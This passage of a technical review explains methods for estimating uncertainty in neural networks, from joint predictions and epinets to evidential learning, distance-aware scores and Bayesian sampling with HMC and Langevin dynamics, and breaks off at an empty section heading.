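Suppose the gambler can toss ten times, choosing a coin each time, and wins a dollar for every head. Tossing only the fair coin earns five dollars on average. A better plan is to toss the one-sided coin first. Half the time it lands heads, and the gambler keeps tossing it and wins ten dollars. The other half, the gambler switches to the fair coin and wins 4.5 dollars on average from the nine remaining tosses. This plan earns 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4.5 = 7.25 dollars on average.

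Nobody can find this plan from the number 0.5 alone. A fixed network's only joint prediction is the product of its separate predictions, which puts the chance of ten heads in a row at about 0.001 for either coin, when the true chance for the one-sided coin is 0.5.

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) prove in *Epistemic Neural Networks* that, in some decision problems, a model with a small log loss on single labels leads to choices no better than random guessing. They also prove that a small joint log loss leads to nearly optimal choices in every decision problem.

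The argument does not apply to one-off decisions or to a prior-data fitted network, which can take the first toss as an input when it predicts the second.

### The Neural Testbed

Osband and colleagues built the Neural Testbed to measure how much this matters for actual methods. The testbed generates its own problems, so the true probabilities are known. A network with random weights and two hidden layers of 50 units assigns every point on a plane a probability for each of two labels. The testbed draws between 1 and 1,000 labeled training points and trains the method under test on them. It then scores the method by the KL divergence between its probabilities and the true ones, either for one label at a time or for the labels of ten random points together. Osband and colleagues tuned every method for a combination of both scores and averaged over three levels of noise.

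| Method | KL divergence, one label | KL divergence, ten labels jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout (switches off random units) | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop (a simple distribution for each weight) | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel (a network that generates weights) | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with prior functions | 0.129 | 1.015 |
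| Stochastic Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

On single labels, the best method improved on the tuned single network by about 5%, and the others performed about the same as that network. On ten labels, Langevin sampling, which adds noise to the training steps so that the weights move through the posterior, reduced the divergence by 31%, but it needed orders of magnitude more computation than the other methods.

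The deep ensemble's joint score was almost the same as that of one network, which suggests that having several sets of weights is not enough. Giving each ensemble member a prior function, a fixed network with random weights whose output is added to the member's own, lowered the joint score by a quarter. The benefit came mainly when training data were scarce. Ordinary members can all reach similar answers after training on a few points, whereas the random functions keep the members' predictions different wherever the data do not force them to agree.

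Osband and colleagues also turned the problems into a game with 1,000 possible actions, each described by 50 numbers. At each step, the player draws one plausible set of probabilities from the method's distribution and takes the action that looks best under it. A method's missed reward over 50,000 steps correlated strongly with its joint score but not significantly with its score on single labels. Langevin sampling was too slow to include.

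The testbed's problems are small and artificial, and the tested networks share the architecture of the network that generated the data, which probably favors the single network. When Osband and colleagues varied the activation functions or the width of the generating network, the ranking on joint predictions hardly changed, but the ranking on single labels sometimes reversed. The testbed therefore gives good evidence that the spread among predictions is informative, but little evidence that averaging improves single probabilities.

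### Confidence far from the training data

The coin example concerns what a correct probability leaves out, but a fixed network can also output badly wrong probabilities where it has no data. Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

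Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, follow an input $x$ outward along a straight line, multiplying it by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually stay in one of them. From there on, the gap between the logits of labels $k$ and $j$ is

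$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j),$$

where $v$ and $a$ are the slopes and constants of that region. In almost every direction one label has the steepest slope, and its lead over the others grows without limit. Softmax then pushes its probability towards 1.

If the gap between two logits grows by 2 with every unit of distance from the decision boundary, the confidence is 0.88 at distance 1, 0.98 at distance 2 and 0.99995 at distance 5. Temperature scaling with a temperature of 2 halves the gap, so the network reaches the same confidence at distance 10 instead of 5. With any correction that only rescales the logits by a fixed factor, confidence still approaches 1 as distance grows.

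The theorem requires that no two labels have identical slopes in any region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition for a normally trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly cover images, whose pixel values have a maximum. Evidence on images shows that confidence is unreliable but not always high. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained several networks on the same data and found that the softmax entropy for the same unfamiliar input could be low, high or anything in between.

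Some fixed networks avoid this problem. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks, which compute their logits from the distance to stored training points, approach equal probabilities for all labels far from the data. For ReLU networks trained on images, they propose adding noise images to the training set and penalizing confidence on them and on the nearby images where the network is most confident. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image collections, with similar test error on the original task. Averaging over many sets of weights is another remedy.

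### Training a network to output its own uncertainty

If one probability is not enough, a network could output a distribution over probabilities. For a coin, this distribution could spread over all values between 0 and 1 when the network has little data and concentrate near one value when it has a lot. Researchers call this a second-order prediction. It would take little compute, because one pass through one network would give both kinds of uncertainty.

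Evidential deep learning is the best-known attempt to represent a network's ignorance with one set of weights. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes a network that outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each label. Adding 1 to each amount gives the parameters $\alpha_k$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of probabilities. The predicted probability of label $k$ is $\alpha_k / \sum_j \alpha_j$. Evidence of 7 for heads and 3 for tails gives a probability of 0.67 for heads. Evidence of 700 and 300 gives 0.70, with far less uncertainty.

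The difficulty is to find a loss that makes the amount of evidence honest. Training data contain labels, never probabilities, so the loss has to compare a distribution over probabilities with a single label. A common form averages the log loss over the predicted distribution $Q$ and adds a penalty for moving away from the uniform distribution $U$:

$$L(Q, y) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\bigl[-\log p(y)\bigr] + \lambda\,\text{KL}(Q \,\|\, U)$$

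Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) show why this fails, starting with $\lambda = 0$. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 75% of its tosses. A distribution that assigns equal probability to heads rates of 0.6 and 0.9 has the right average, but its average log loss on these tosses is 0.633. Putting all the probability on 0.75 lowers the loss to 0.562. Because log loss is convex, concentrating a distribution on its average always lowers the loss. The network therefore minimizes its loss by being completely certain of the heads rate, no matter how many tosses it has seen.

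The penalty prevents this collapse but creates another problem. It applies to every training example separately, so its influence does not fade as data accumulate. If a share $h$ of the tosses are heads, the distribution with the lowest average loss is proportional to

$$p^{\,h/\lambda}\,(1-p)^{(1-h)/\lambda}.$$

Bayes' rule would give the same distribution, from a uniform prior, after exactly $1/\lambda$ tosses. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the network's best output matches the belief of someone who has seen ten tosses, however many there were. The choice of $\lambda$ therefore sets the amount of uncertainty. In simulations of ten tosses of a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues saw the best output move from full certainty to almost complete ignorance as $\lambda$ rose from 0.00001 to 10. They prove that too small a $\lambda$ violates the requirement that uncertainty fall with more data, and that too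 large a $\lambda$ violates the requirement that it vanish as the data grow without limit. They concede that there may be values in between that neither proof rules out.

The next question is whether a cleverer loss could work. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) carry the idea of a proper scoring rule over to second-order predictions. If a forecaster believes $Q$ but reports $\hat Q$, the expected loss is

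$$S(\hat Q, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\,\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim p}\bigl[L(\hat Q, Y)\bigr] = \sum_y \bar p(y)\,L(\hat Q, y),$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of $Q$. The forecaster's belief enters the right-hand side only through this average. For both of the gambler's coins the average is 0.5, so any report has the same expected loss for one coin as for the other. A strictly proper rule would need the honest report about each coin to be the only best one. No such rule can exist, because the same reports are best for both coins.

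Bengs and colleagues' own proofs cover two families of losses. One family, which includes the loss above, sometimes favors a vaguer report that gives the true label less probability. Under the loss above, a forecaster who knows that a coin is fair gets a better expected score by reporting doubt. They show that deep evidential regression, which predicts numbers instead of labels, has the same defect. The other family ranks reports by the average probability they give to the actual label. Bengs and colleagues state that no continuous loss in this family can be proper even in the weak sense, but this claim appears too strong. With two labels, the Brier score of the average probability fits their description, and no report beats the honest one under it. However, every dishonest report with the same average ties with the honest one, so the loss still gives the forecaster no incentive to report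 epistemic uncertainty honestly.

Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty requires a prior, and that the prior affects how much uncertainty the method reports. Defenders of evidential deep learning mostly accept the proofs and make weaker claims. To detect unfamiliar inputs, a method only has to give them higher scores than familiar ones. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, accept that the methods do well on such tasks, but find that the scores do not match how much a network's predictions would vary if it had been trained on fresh samples of the data. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses the method as a heuristic, and relies on an entropy penalty and early stopping to keep the distribution from collapsing to a point. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty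 for Deep Learning* (2026) keeps the single network but replaces the theory with possibility theory, a different mathematical treatment of belief, and reports competitive benchmark results. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) notes that few researchers have checked whether such estimates of epistemic uncertainty are calibrated. Until they are checked, a high evidential score is a reason to look at an input more closely, but it should not be used as a probability in a calculation.

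### Adding a random input to one network

The proofs concern training on single labels without a prior. Osband and colleagues supply the prior through the architecture. Their epistemic neural network takes a random number or list of numbers $z$, called the epistemic index, along with the input $x$. For a joint prediction, the computer draws many values of $z$, multiplies the probabilities of the separate labels for each value, and averages the products:

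$$\hat P(y_1, \dots, y_\tau) = \mathbb{E}_z\Bigl[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau} \text{Softmax}\bigl(f(x_t, z)\bigr)_{y_t}\Bigr]$$

For the one-sided coin, such a network can predict heads when $z$ is positive and tails when it is negative. Its average prediction is then 0.5, and so is its probability for two heads. For the fair coin, it can output 0.5 for every $z$, which gives a probability of 0.25 for two heads.

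The version that needs the least computation is the epinet, a small network attached to an ordinary one. The ordinary network computes its logits and passes its internal features to the epinet, which computes a correction that depends on $z$. This correction is the sum of a trainable part and a prior network with fixed random weights. Before training, the prior network makes the predictions vary with $z$. Training then adjusts the trainable part until the corrected logits fit the labels for every likely value of $z$. This cancels the variation where there are data but leaves it elsewhere.

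Osband and colleagues attached an epinet to a frozen image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The combined model had a far lower joint log loss than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer weights than two of those networks. Classification error and log loss on single labels hardly changed, as in the Neural Testbed. Differences in joint log loss are hard to measure on groups of randomly chosen photographs unless the groups are very large, so they used a special scheme to choose the photographs. The advantage may therefore be a different size on other groups.

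An epinet can express epistemic uncertainty with one set of weights, but it needs a well-chosen prior network. Osband and colleagues call the design and scale of this network essential to good performance, and their proof that the method can match exact Bayesian predictions covers only linear regression with Gaussian noise. A badly scaled prior network would give too much or too little variation, much as a badly chosen $\lambda$ does in evidential deep learning, but data can cancel the variation from a prior network, unlike the effect of $\lambda$.

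### Learning from several labels per input

Bengs and colleagues argue that nobody could learn a second-order distribution from observed probabilities, because the true probability for a given input is fixed. Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, avoid this objection by looking at groups of inputs. Their example is a network that gives many X-ray scans a 50% chance of needing a cast. Either every scan in the group is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly do not, and the network cannot tell which are which. In either case, one label per scan produces half "yes" and half "no".

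A second doctor's independent opinion on each scan separates the two cases. The doctors disagree on about half the scans if every scan is ambiguous, and on none if every scan is clear. For a scan with true probability $p$, the probability of disagreement is $2p(1-p)$. If the doctors disagree on 20 of 100 scans, the average of $p(1-p)$ is 0.1. The total variance of a single label is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so 0.1 of it is noise within scans and the remaining 0.15 comes from differences between scans that the network has lumped together.

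Ahdritz and colleagues call a model higher-order calibrated if the mixture of probabilities it predicts for a group matches the true mixture in that group. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over the group, without any assumption about how nature generates the data. A model can be approximately calibrated in this sense by training it to predict sets of $k$ labels, or by collecting $k$ labels for inputs in each of its groups after training. Two labels per input are enough to split the variance. Recovering the full mixture requires more labels, because the error bound shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. With two possible labels, the bound still includes an error of 0.1 at 100 labels per input.

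This method replaces the prior with data that many applications can't supply. Several doctors can read the same scan, but whether a patient has a heart attack within a year can be observed only once. Ahdritz and colleagues accept this limit as inherent in the task. The guarantee also describes the average over a group, not a particular scan, and it holds for inputs from the same source as the repeated labels, so it doesn't ensure that the model will flag a scan from an unfamiliar machine.

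### Measuring the distance from the training data

Distance-aware methods address unfamiliar inputs directly, with one pass through one network. They work on the features, which are the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. The following three are the best known:

- **DUQ** (deterministic uncertainty quantification) learns a center for each label in the space of features and scores an input by its distance from the centers.
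- **SNGP** (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.
- **DDU** (deep deterministic uncertainty) leaves the ordinary softmax layer in place. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each label and uses the density of a new input's features as a measure of familiarity.

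DUQ and SNGP each give a single score that mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Mukhoti and colleagues, who developed DDU, point out that an ambiguous input halfway between two of DUQ's centers is far from both, so it looks the same as an input far from all of them. DDU separates the two uncertainties, reading aleatoric uncertainty from the softmax entropy and epistemic uncertainty from the density. According to *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), DDU is also considerably easier to implement than DUQ.

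All three depend on features that preserve distance. An ordinary network may map an unfamiliar image to the same features as a familiar one, a failure known as feature collapse, and then no score computed from the features can find it. To prevent this, the designers try to keep distances between features within fixed multiples of the distances between inputs:

$$K_L\, d(x_1, x_2) \;\le\; d\bigl(f(x_1), f(x_2)\bigr) \;\le\; K_U\, d(x_1, x_2)$$

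The lower bound stops the network from mapping different inputs to the same output, and the upper bound stops small changes in the input from causing large changes in the output. SNGP and DDU use residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. DUQ instead penalizes the network's gradients, which is slower and makes training less stable.

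Mukhoti and colleagues tested the methods on networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs sorted into ten classes. The results below are the percentage chance that a method assigns more uncertainty to an image from another collection than to a CIFAR-10 image, so guessing would give 50.

| Method | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 88.4 |
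| DUQ | 93.7 | 85.9 | 86.8 |
| SNGP | 94.0 | 91.1 | 90.0 |
| DDU | 97.9 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Ensemble of five (total entropy) | 97.7 | 92.1 | 90.1 |

DDU matches the ensemble with about a fifth of the computation, and Gillis and Trappenberg also put its detection of unfamiliar inputs in the top tier. However, the ordinary softmax network was already right about 90% of the time, and DUQ did worse than that network on all three collections. DDU also behaved as the definitions of the two uncertainties require. When Mukhoti and colleagues trained it on larger and larger sets of handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, the feature density rose while the softmax entropy stayed about the same.

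The method is sensitive to the architecture. With LeNet and VGG-16, two older designs without residual connections, the densities of digits and pictures of clothing overlapped, so DDU could not tell them apart. Its score also only ranks inputs. A system can use the score to send unfamiliar inputs to a human, but it gives no corrected probability or joint prediction. Density measures how many similar inputs the training data contained, not whether their labels were enough to determine the right prediction. Before the first toss, both of the gambler's coins could be equally unfamiliar and get the same score, although the gambler could learn something only by tossing the one-sided coin.

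## Sampling many sets of weights from a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian averaging changes the network's probabilities, unlike a feature density, which can show that an input is unfamiliar but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose three sampled sets of weights give logits of 0, 4 and 8 for the same input. The sigmoid function turns these into probabilities of 0.5, 0.982 and 0.9997, which average 0.827. A single network with the middle logit, 4, outputs 0.982. The average is lower because the sigmoid is almost flat at high logits, so going from 4 to 8 adds only 0.018 to the probability, while going from 4 to 0 removes 0.482.

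If all three sets of weights give an input a logit of 4, averaging leaves its probability at 0.982. Scaling the single network's logits with a temperature of 2.55 would instead lower the probability to 0.827 for both inputs. Averaging therefore reduces confidence only where the sampled weights disagree, which helps only if disagreement is a sign of error. In the example, a probability of 0.827 gets a better log loss than 0.982 unless the predicted label is right more than about 93% of the time.

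### Confidence far from the data

Averaging over weights provably helps for inputs far from the training data. The confidence of a ReLU network with fixed weights approaches 1 along almost every straight line away from the data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) shows that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to prevent this when there are two labels.

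The last layer multiplies the features $\phi$ of an input by weights $w$ to get the logit. If $w$ has a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the logit also has a normal distribution, with mean $m = \mu^\top\phi$ and variance $v = \phi^\top\Sigma\phi$. Far from the data, the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion to distance, so the mean and the standard deviation of the logit grow at the same rate. The average of the sigmoid over a normal distribution has no exact formula. Replacing the sigmoid with the probit function, a curve of almost the same shape, gives a good approximation:

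$$p \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right)$$

Suppose that the logit has mean $d$ and standard deviation $d$ at distance $d$ from the decision boundary.

| Distance $d$ | Confidence with fixed weights | Confidence after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.821 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.829 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.831 |

At large distances, almost every sampled logit is so large in magnitude that its probability is close to 0 or 1. The average probability is then the share of sampled sets of weights that favor the label. If the logits are normally distributed with a mean one standard deviation above zero, that share is 84%, slightly more than the approximation gives.

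Averaged confidence can still level off at a high value, about 0.99 if the standard deviation is a third of the mean. The proof doesn't require the normal distribution to be a posterior, as Kristiadi and colleagues point out. Any normal distribution with some width in every direction keeps confidence below 1, so the theorem supports averaging over weights more than it supports Bayes' rule.

Kristiadi and colleagues' experiments had mixed results. They trained a network to distinguish two easily confused classes of CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on noise images with pixel values multiplied by 100. The ordinary network's mean confidence on the noise was 98.9%. Temperature scaling lowered it to 97.6%, and averaging over the last layer's weights lowered it to 50.6%. Averaging also lowered mean confidence on real test photographs from 96.3% to 76.4%. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes and noise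 multiplied by 2,000, last-layer averaging lowered confidence from 98.7% to 17.4%. With ten classes of handwritten digits, however, last-layer averaging left confidence on such noise at 99.9%, and only a distribution over the weights of all layers lowered it, to 55.6%. The tests also favored the method somewhat, because the researchers chose the width of the prior partly to give low confidence on noise images.

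### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Using the posterior itself requires drawing weights from it. The posterior probabilities of two sets of weights are easy to compare, because the unknown denominator $p(D)$ in Bayes' rule cancels in their ratio, but there are too many possible sets to list. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods instead produce a sequence, or chain, of sets of weights. Each set depends on the previous one, and the rules for moving ensure that in the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability.

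Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the standard reference method. Neal (2011), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, compares it to a frictionless puck that slides over a landscape. The position of the puck is the list of weights, and the height of the landscape is

$$U(w) = -\log p(D \mid w) - \log p(w),$$

which is the ordinary training loss plus a penalty from the prior. Low ground corresponds to high posterior probability. Each round has four steps:

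1. Draw a random momentum $r$, with one number per weight, from a standard normal distribution.
2. Simulate the movement of the puck for $L$ small steps of size $\varepsilon$. In each step, change the momentum by half a step, the weights by a full step, and the momentum by another half step:

$$r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \varepsilon r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\nabla U(w)$$

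3. Compute the total energy $H = U(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert r \rVert^2$ at the start and at the end, and accept the new weights with probability $\min(1, e^{H_\text{start} - H_\text{end}})$.
4. If the test rejects the new weights, record the old ones again. Then return to the first step.

For example, suppose a single weight has a standard normal posterior, so that $U(w) = w^2/2$. The puck starts at $w = 0$ with momentum 1 and energy 0.5. One step of size 0.3 moves it to $w = 0.3$ with momentum 0.955 and energy 0.501, so the acceptance probability is 0.999. One step of size 1.5 moves it to $w = 1.5$ with momentum −0.125 and energy 1.133, so the acceptance probability is 0.53.

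Frictionless motion conserves energy, so with a perfect simulation the acceptance probability would always be 1, as *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) explains. A computer has to simulate the motion in finite steps, which changes the energy slightly, and the accept-or-reject test exactly removes the resulting bias.

The momentum lets the chain travel far in one direction instead of moving back and forth at random. In the one-weight example, a perfect simulation that lasts $\pi/2$ units of time ends at a weight equal to the starting momentum, which is a draw from the posterior that is independent of the starting weight. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) applied this rule to real networks, setting the simulation length to $\pi/2$ times the prior's standard deviation. For an image classifier this meant 70,248 steps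 per draw, each with a gradient over the whole training set. A simulation that is too long wastes computation because the puck turns back towards its start. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a popular version of HMC, stops the simulation automatically when this happens.

On large networks, HMC needs smaller steps to keep its acceptance rate up, because the energy error grows with the number of weights. The chain also seldom crosses the high-energy regions between separate minima, a limitation that *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) emphasizes.

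### Langevin sampling with small batches

Ordinary training avoids the cost of full gradients by estimating each gradient from a small random batch of examples. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, does the same for sampling. With $N$ training examples and a batch $B$ of $n$ of them, the update is

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Bigl(\nabla \log p(w_t) + \frac{N}{n}\sum_{i \in B}\nabla\log p(y_i \mid x_i, w_t)\Bigr) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi_t,$$

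where $\xi_t$ is a list of random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The first term in the large brackets pulls the weights towards the prior, and the second pulls them towards a better fit to the data. Without the noise $\xi_t$ this would be ordinary training with a weight penalty, and the weights would settle near a low point of $U$. The noise keeps them moving, and its size relative to $\varepsilon$ makes the chain follow the posterior when the steps are very small.

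The chain samples from a different distribution when the steps are larger. In the one-weight example, where the true variance is 1, the update with an exact gradient gives a long-run variance of $1/(1 - \varepsilon/4)$, which is 1.11 for a step size of 0.4. Small batches add a second error because the estimated gradient is noisy. If this noise has a variance of 10, the long-run variance at the same step size rises to 2.22, more than twice the true value. Reducing the step size to 0.04 brings the variance back to 1.11, but the chain then needs about ten times as many steps to explore the distribution. SGLD has no accept-or-reject test to correct either error, because the test would need the loss on the full dataset.

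In a real network, the batch noise is much stronger for some weights than for others. Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, measured the effect of this unevenness on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers. They reported the squared error in the samples' average squared value, relative to the variance. For an elongated normal distribution, SGLD's error was 0.033 when the noise was equally strong in all directions and 0.184 when it was uneven. On another of their three test distributions, uneven noise made SGLD more accurate, so both the size and the direction of the effect depend on the shape of the posterior.

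### Chains that start from trained networks

Until recently, many attempts to sample neural networks failed before these biases mattered. Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found that chains for small ReLU networks often got stuck almost immediately at poor starting points. HMC with fixed settings beat a plain linear model in only 1% of their experiments. Their remedy was to train several networks in the ordinary way and start one chain from each. Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues (2025), in *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles*, combined this idea with a faster sampler. Their recipe has three stages:

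1. Train a deep ensemble.
2. Run a warm-up of 50,000 steps from each trained network, while the program adjusts the step size and other settings. Discard these steps.
3. Run 10,000 more steps in each chain, and keep every tenth or every hundredth set of weights.

The warm-up is necessary because a trained network is not a typical draw from the posterior. If 1,000 weights had independent standard normal posteriors, the most probable setting would be all zeros, but almost every draw would lie about 32 away from it. There are so many more settings at that distance than near the peak that they hold most of the probability despite their lower density.

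The sampler belongs to a family called microcanonical. In HMC the puck speeds up and slows down, whereas here the weights always move at the same speed and only their direction $u$ changes. With $d$ weights, the equations are

$$dw = u\,dt, \qquad du = (I - uu^\top)\Bigl(\frac{\nabla\log p(w \mid D)}{d-1}\,dt + \eta\,dB\Bigr),$$

where $dB$ is random noise and $\eta$ sets its strength. The factor $I - uu^\top$ removes the part of the gradient and the noise that points along the direction of travel, so what remains can only turn the path. If the weights are moving east and the gradient points north-east, only its northern part has an effect. In continuous time, the long-run distribution of $w$ is the posterior for any strength of the noise. The noise only helps the chain to reach new regions sooner.

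This method also has to take finite steps, but it has no accept-or-reject test. Instead, the program monitors how much the energy changes per step and reduces the step size when the change is too large. This leaves some bias, which Sommer and colleagues (2025) consider small compared with the errors from a poor starting point and too few samples.

Sommer, Diao and colleagues later extended the method to small batches, using the batch noise in place of $\eta\,dB$. They prove that uneven noise makes the long-run distribution wrong. On the elongated normal distribution, the error rose from 0.003 with even noise to 0.502 with uneven noise that was correlated between directions. They therefore keep a running estimate of the noise for each weight and rescale the weights so that the noise is roughly equal in all directions. This lowered the error to 0.055. For large networks, they also discard any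 step whose energy change is unusually large. They acknowledge that some bias remains.

Sommer and Rügamer (2026) defend these shortcuts in their position paper *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*. They argue that in a network with many weights, an exact test would reject almost every proposal, and the few distinct samples left would give a worse estimate than many slightly biased ones. They concede that nobody can guarantee convergence with a realistic amount of computation, so sampling is also an approximate method. The case for it then rests more on how well the averaged predictions do in practice than on the fact that the exact algorithm would eventually be right.

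Averaging the chains equally causes another problem. In the earlier example with two settings, A and B, A has 75% of the posterior probability, and the correct average prediction is 0.75. If one chain stays at A and another stays at B, an equal average gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. More samples from each chain would not correct this, because neither chain contains information about how often a perfect sampler would visit the other region.

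### Cheaper approximations

Three common methods avoid long chains by approximating the posterior with a normal distribution, which is easy to draw weights from.

The Laplace approximation treats a trained network as a peak of the posterior. It measures how sharply $U$ curves there in every direction and uses the inverse of this curvature as the covariance, so a curvature of 4 in one direction gives a variance of 0.25. The method needs no retraining, which suits people who already have a working network. Kristiadi and colleagues used it in their experiments. It assumes that the posterior has a single peak and that its shape can be inferred from the curvature there. The full table of curvatures is too large to store for a big network, so users often keep only part of it or apply the method to the last layer alone.

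Variational inference approximates the posterior with a distribution $q$ from a simple family, training the parameters of $q$ to minimize the KL divergence from $q$ to the posterior. The usual choice, known as mean-field, treats the weights as independent and gives each its own mean and variance, which doubles the number of parameters. This tends to make $q$ too narrow. If two weights in a normal posterior have a correlation of 0.9 and each has a variance of 1, the best independent approximation gives each a variance of only 0.19. The divergence heavily penalizes any probability that $q$ puts where the posterior has almost none, so $q$ shrinks to fit inside the posterior's narrow, slanted shape.

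SWAG (stochastic weight averaging Gaussian) continues ordinary training with a fairly high learning rate after the network has reached a good solution. It records the weights at intervals and fits a normal distribution with their mean and a simplified version of their covariance. This adds little computation but assumes that the scatter of weights during training has the same shape and size as the posterior. That scatter also depends on the learning rate and the batch size, neither of which appears in Bayes' rule.

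All three usually describe one region around one solution. When Izmailov and colleagues plotted the posterior on a plane through three draws from a single HMC chain, the draws lay in three apparently separate regions of high density. A single normal distribution cannot represent separate regions like these, but it may still give useful predictions if networks sampled from one region already disagree on inputs where the prediction should be uncertain.

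### What the prior does

The usual prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance $\alpha^2$ for every weight. Its negative logarithm is

$$-\log p(w) = \frac{\lVert w \rVert^2}{2\alpha^2} + \text{constant},$$

so it has the same effect on $U$ as weight decay, the common penalty on large weights. A weight of 2 adds 2 to $U$ when the prior variance is 1, and 20 when it is 0.1.

Such a prior looks arbitrary, because nobody has beliefs about individual weights. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) explains its effect using a very small network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. The weights 1 and 4 give the same function as 2 and 2, because both products are 4. With a prior variance of 1, the penalty is 8.5 for 1 and 4 but only 4 for 2 and 2, so the prior favors the balanced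 pair. Both pairs fit any data equally well, so more data does not weaken this preference.

They then consider $M$ such pairs of weights that together have to produce a slope of $\beta$. Each weight keeps a mean of 0 and almost its full prior variance, and the covariance between the two weights in a pair is only $\beta/M$. With 100 pairs and a slope of 1, the covariance is 0.01. Each weight's posterior is then almost the same as its prior, although the network has learned the slope. Researchers can therefore learn very little about what a large network has learned from the posterior of an individual weight, and have to examine the network's predictions.

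Izmailov and colleagues found that predictions on familiar data depend little on the exact width of the prior. On images and film reviews, networks sampled under a wide range of prior variances beat the ordinary trained network. They suggest this may be because averaging the very confident classifiers that a wide prior favors need not give an overconfident prediction. If eight of ten sampled networks give a label a probability near 1 and two give it one near 0, the average is about 0.8. For some test images, the networks in their chain did alternate between such confident predictions.

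The prior variance matters more where there are few data. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, under the Laplace approximation, confidence falls as the prior variance rises. They warn that a very large variance also makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs, and that tuning the variance on ordinary validation data does not determine how the network should behave far from the training data.

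Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that raising the posterior to a power greater than 1, which concentrates it around its peaks, improved predictions. Critics have also argued that this "cold posterior" effect shows the standard prior must be wrong. Izmailov and colleagues traced most of the effect to data augmentation, the practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images. The copies add information that the standard likelihood formula does not count properly. Without augmentation the effect disappeared, which greatly weakens it as evidence against the prior.

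### Why standard convergence checks mislead

Statisticians usually check a sampler by running several chains from different starts. The most common diagnostic, $\hat{R}$, compares the variance of the pooled samples to the average variance within each chain. A value near 1 means the chains cover the same region, and a larger value suggests some are stuck.

The network with two weights shows how this check can fail. One chain may sample near the weights 2 and 2, and the other near −2 and −2. If each weight has a variance of 0.01 within a chain, its variance over both chains is about 4, or 400 times as large. This would count as a serious failure, but both chains describe the same function, so a chain loses nothing by sampling only one of these equivalent copies. Larger networks have many more copies. Ten hidden units in a layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the output. With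 tanh, an activation function that is symmetric around zero, reversing all the signs of any unit also leaves the output unchanged.

One alternative is to calculate $\hat{R}$ for the predictions. Izmailov and colleagues found values below 1.1 for about 91% of predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on film reviews, while some individual weights had very large values. This is good evidence that their chains agreed about the test examples, but not that they would agree on unfamiliar inputs. Chains that all missed the same important region would also produce low values. Sommer and Rügamer warn that checks on predictions can give a misleading impression of uniformity.

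Sommer and colleagues (2024) also proposed a check that splits each chain into parts and compares them. It shows whether a chain has settled in its own region, without penalizing it for being in a different copy from the others, but it cannot show how much of the posterior lies elsewhere. No existing diagnostic measures this for a large network, and Sommer and Rügamer regard better checks as an open problem.

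### The cost of each prediction

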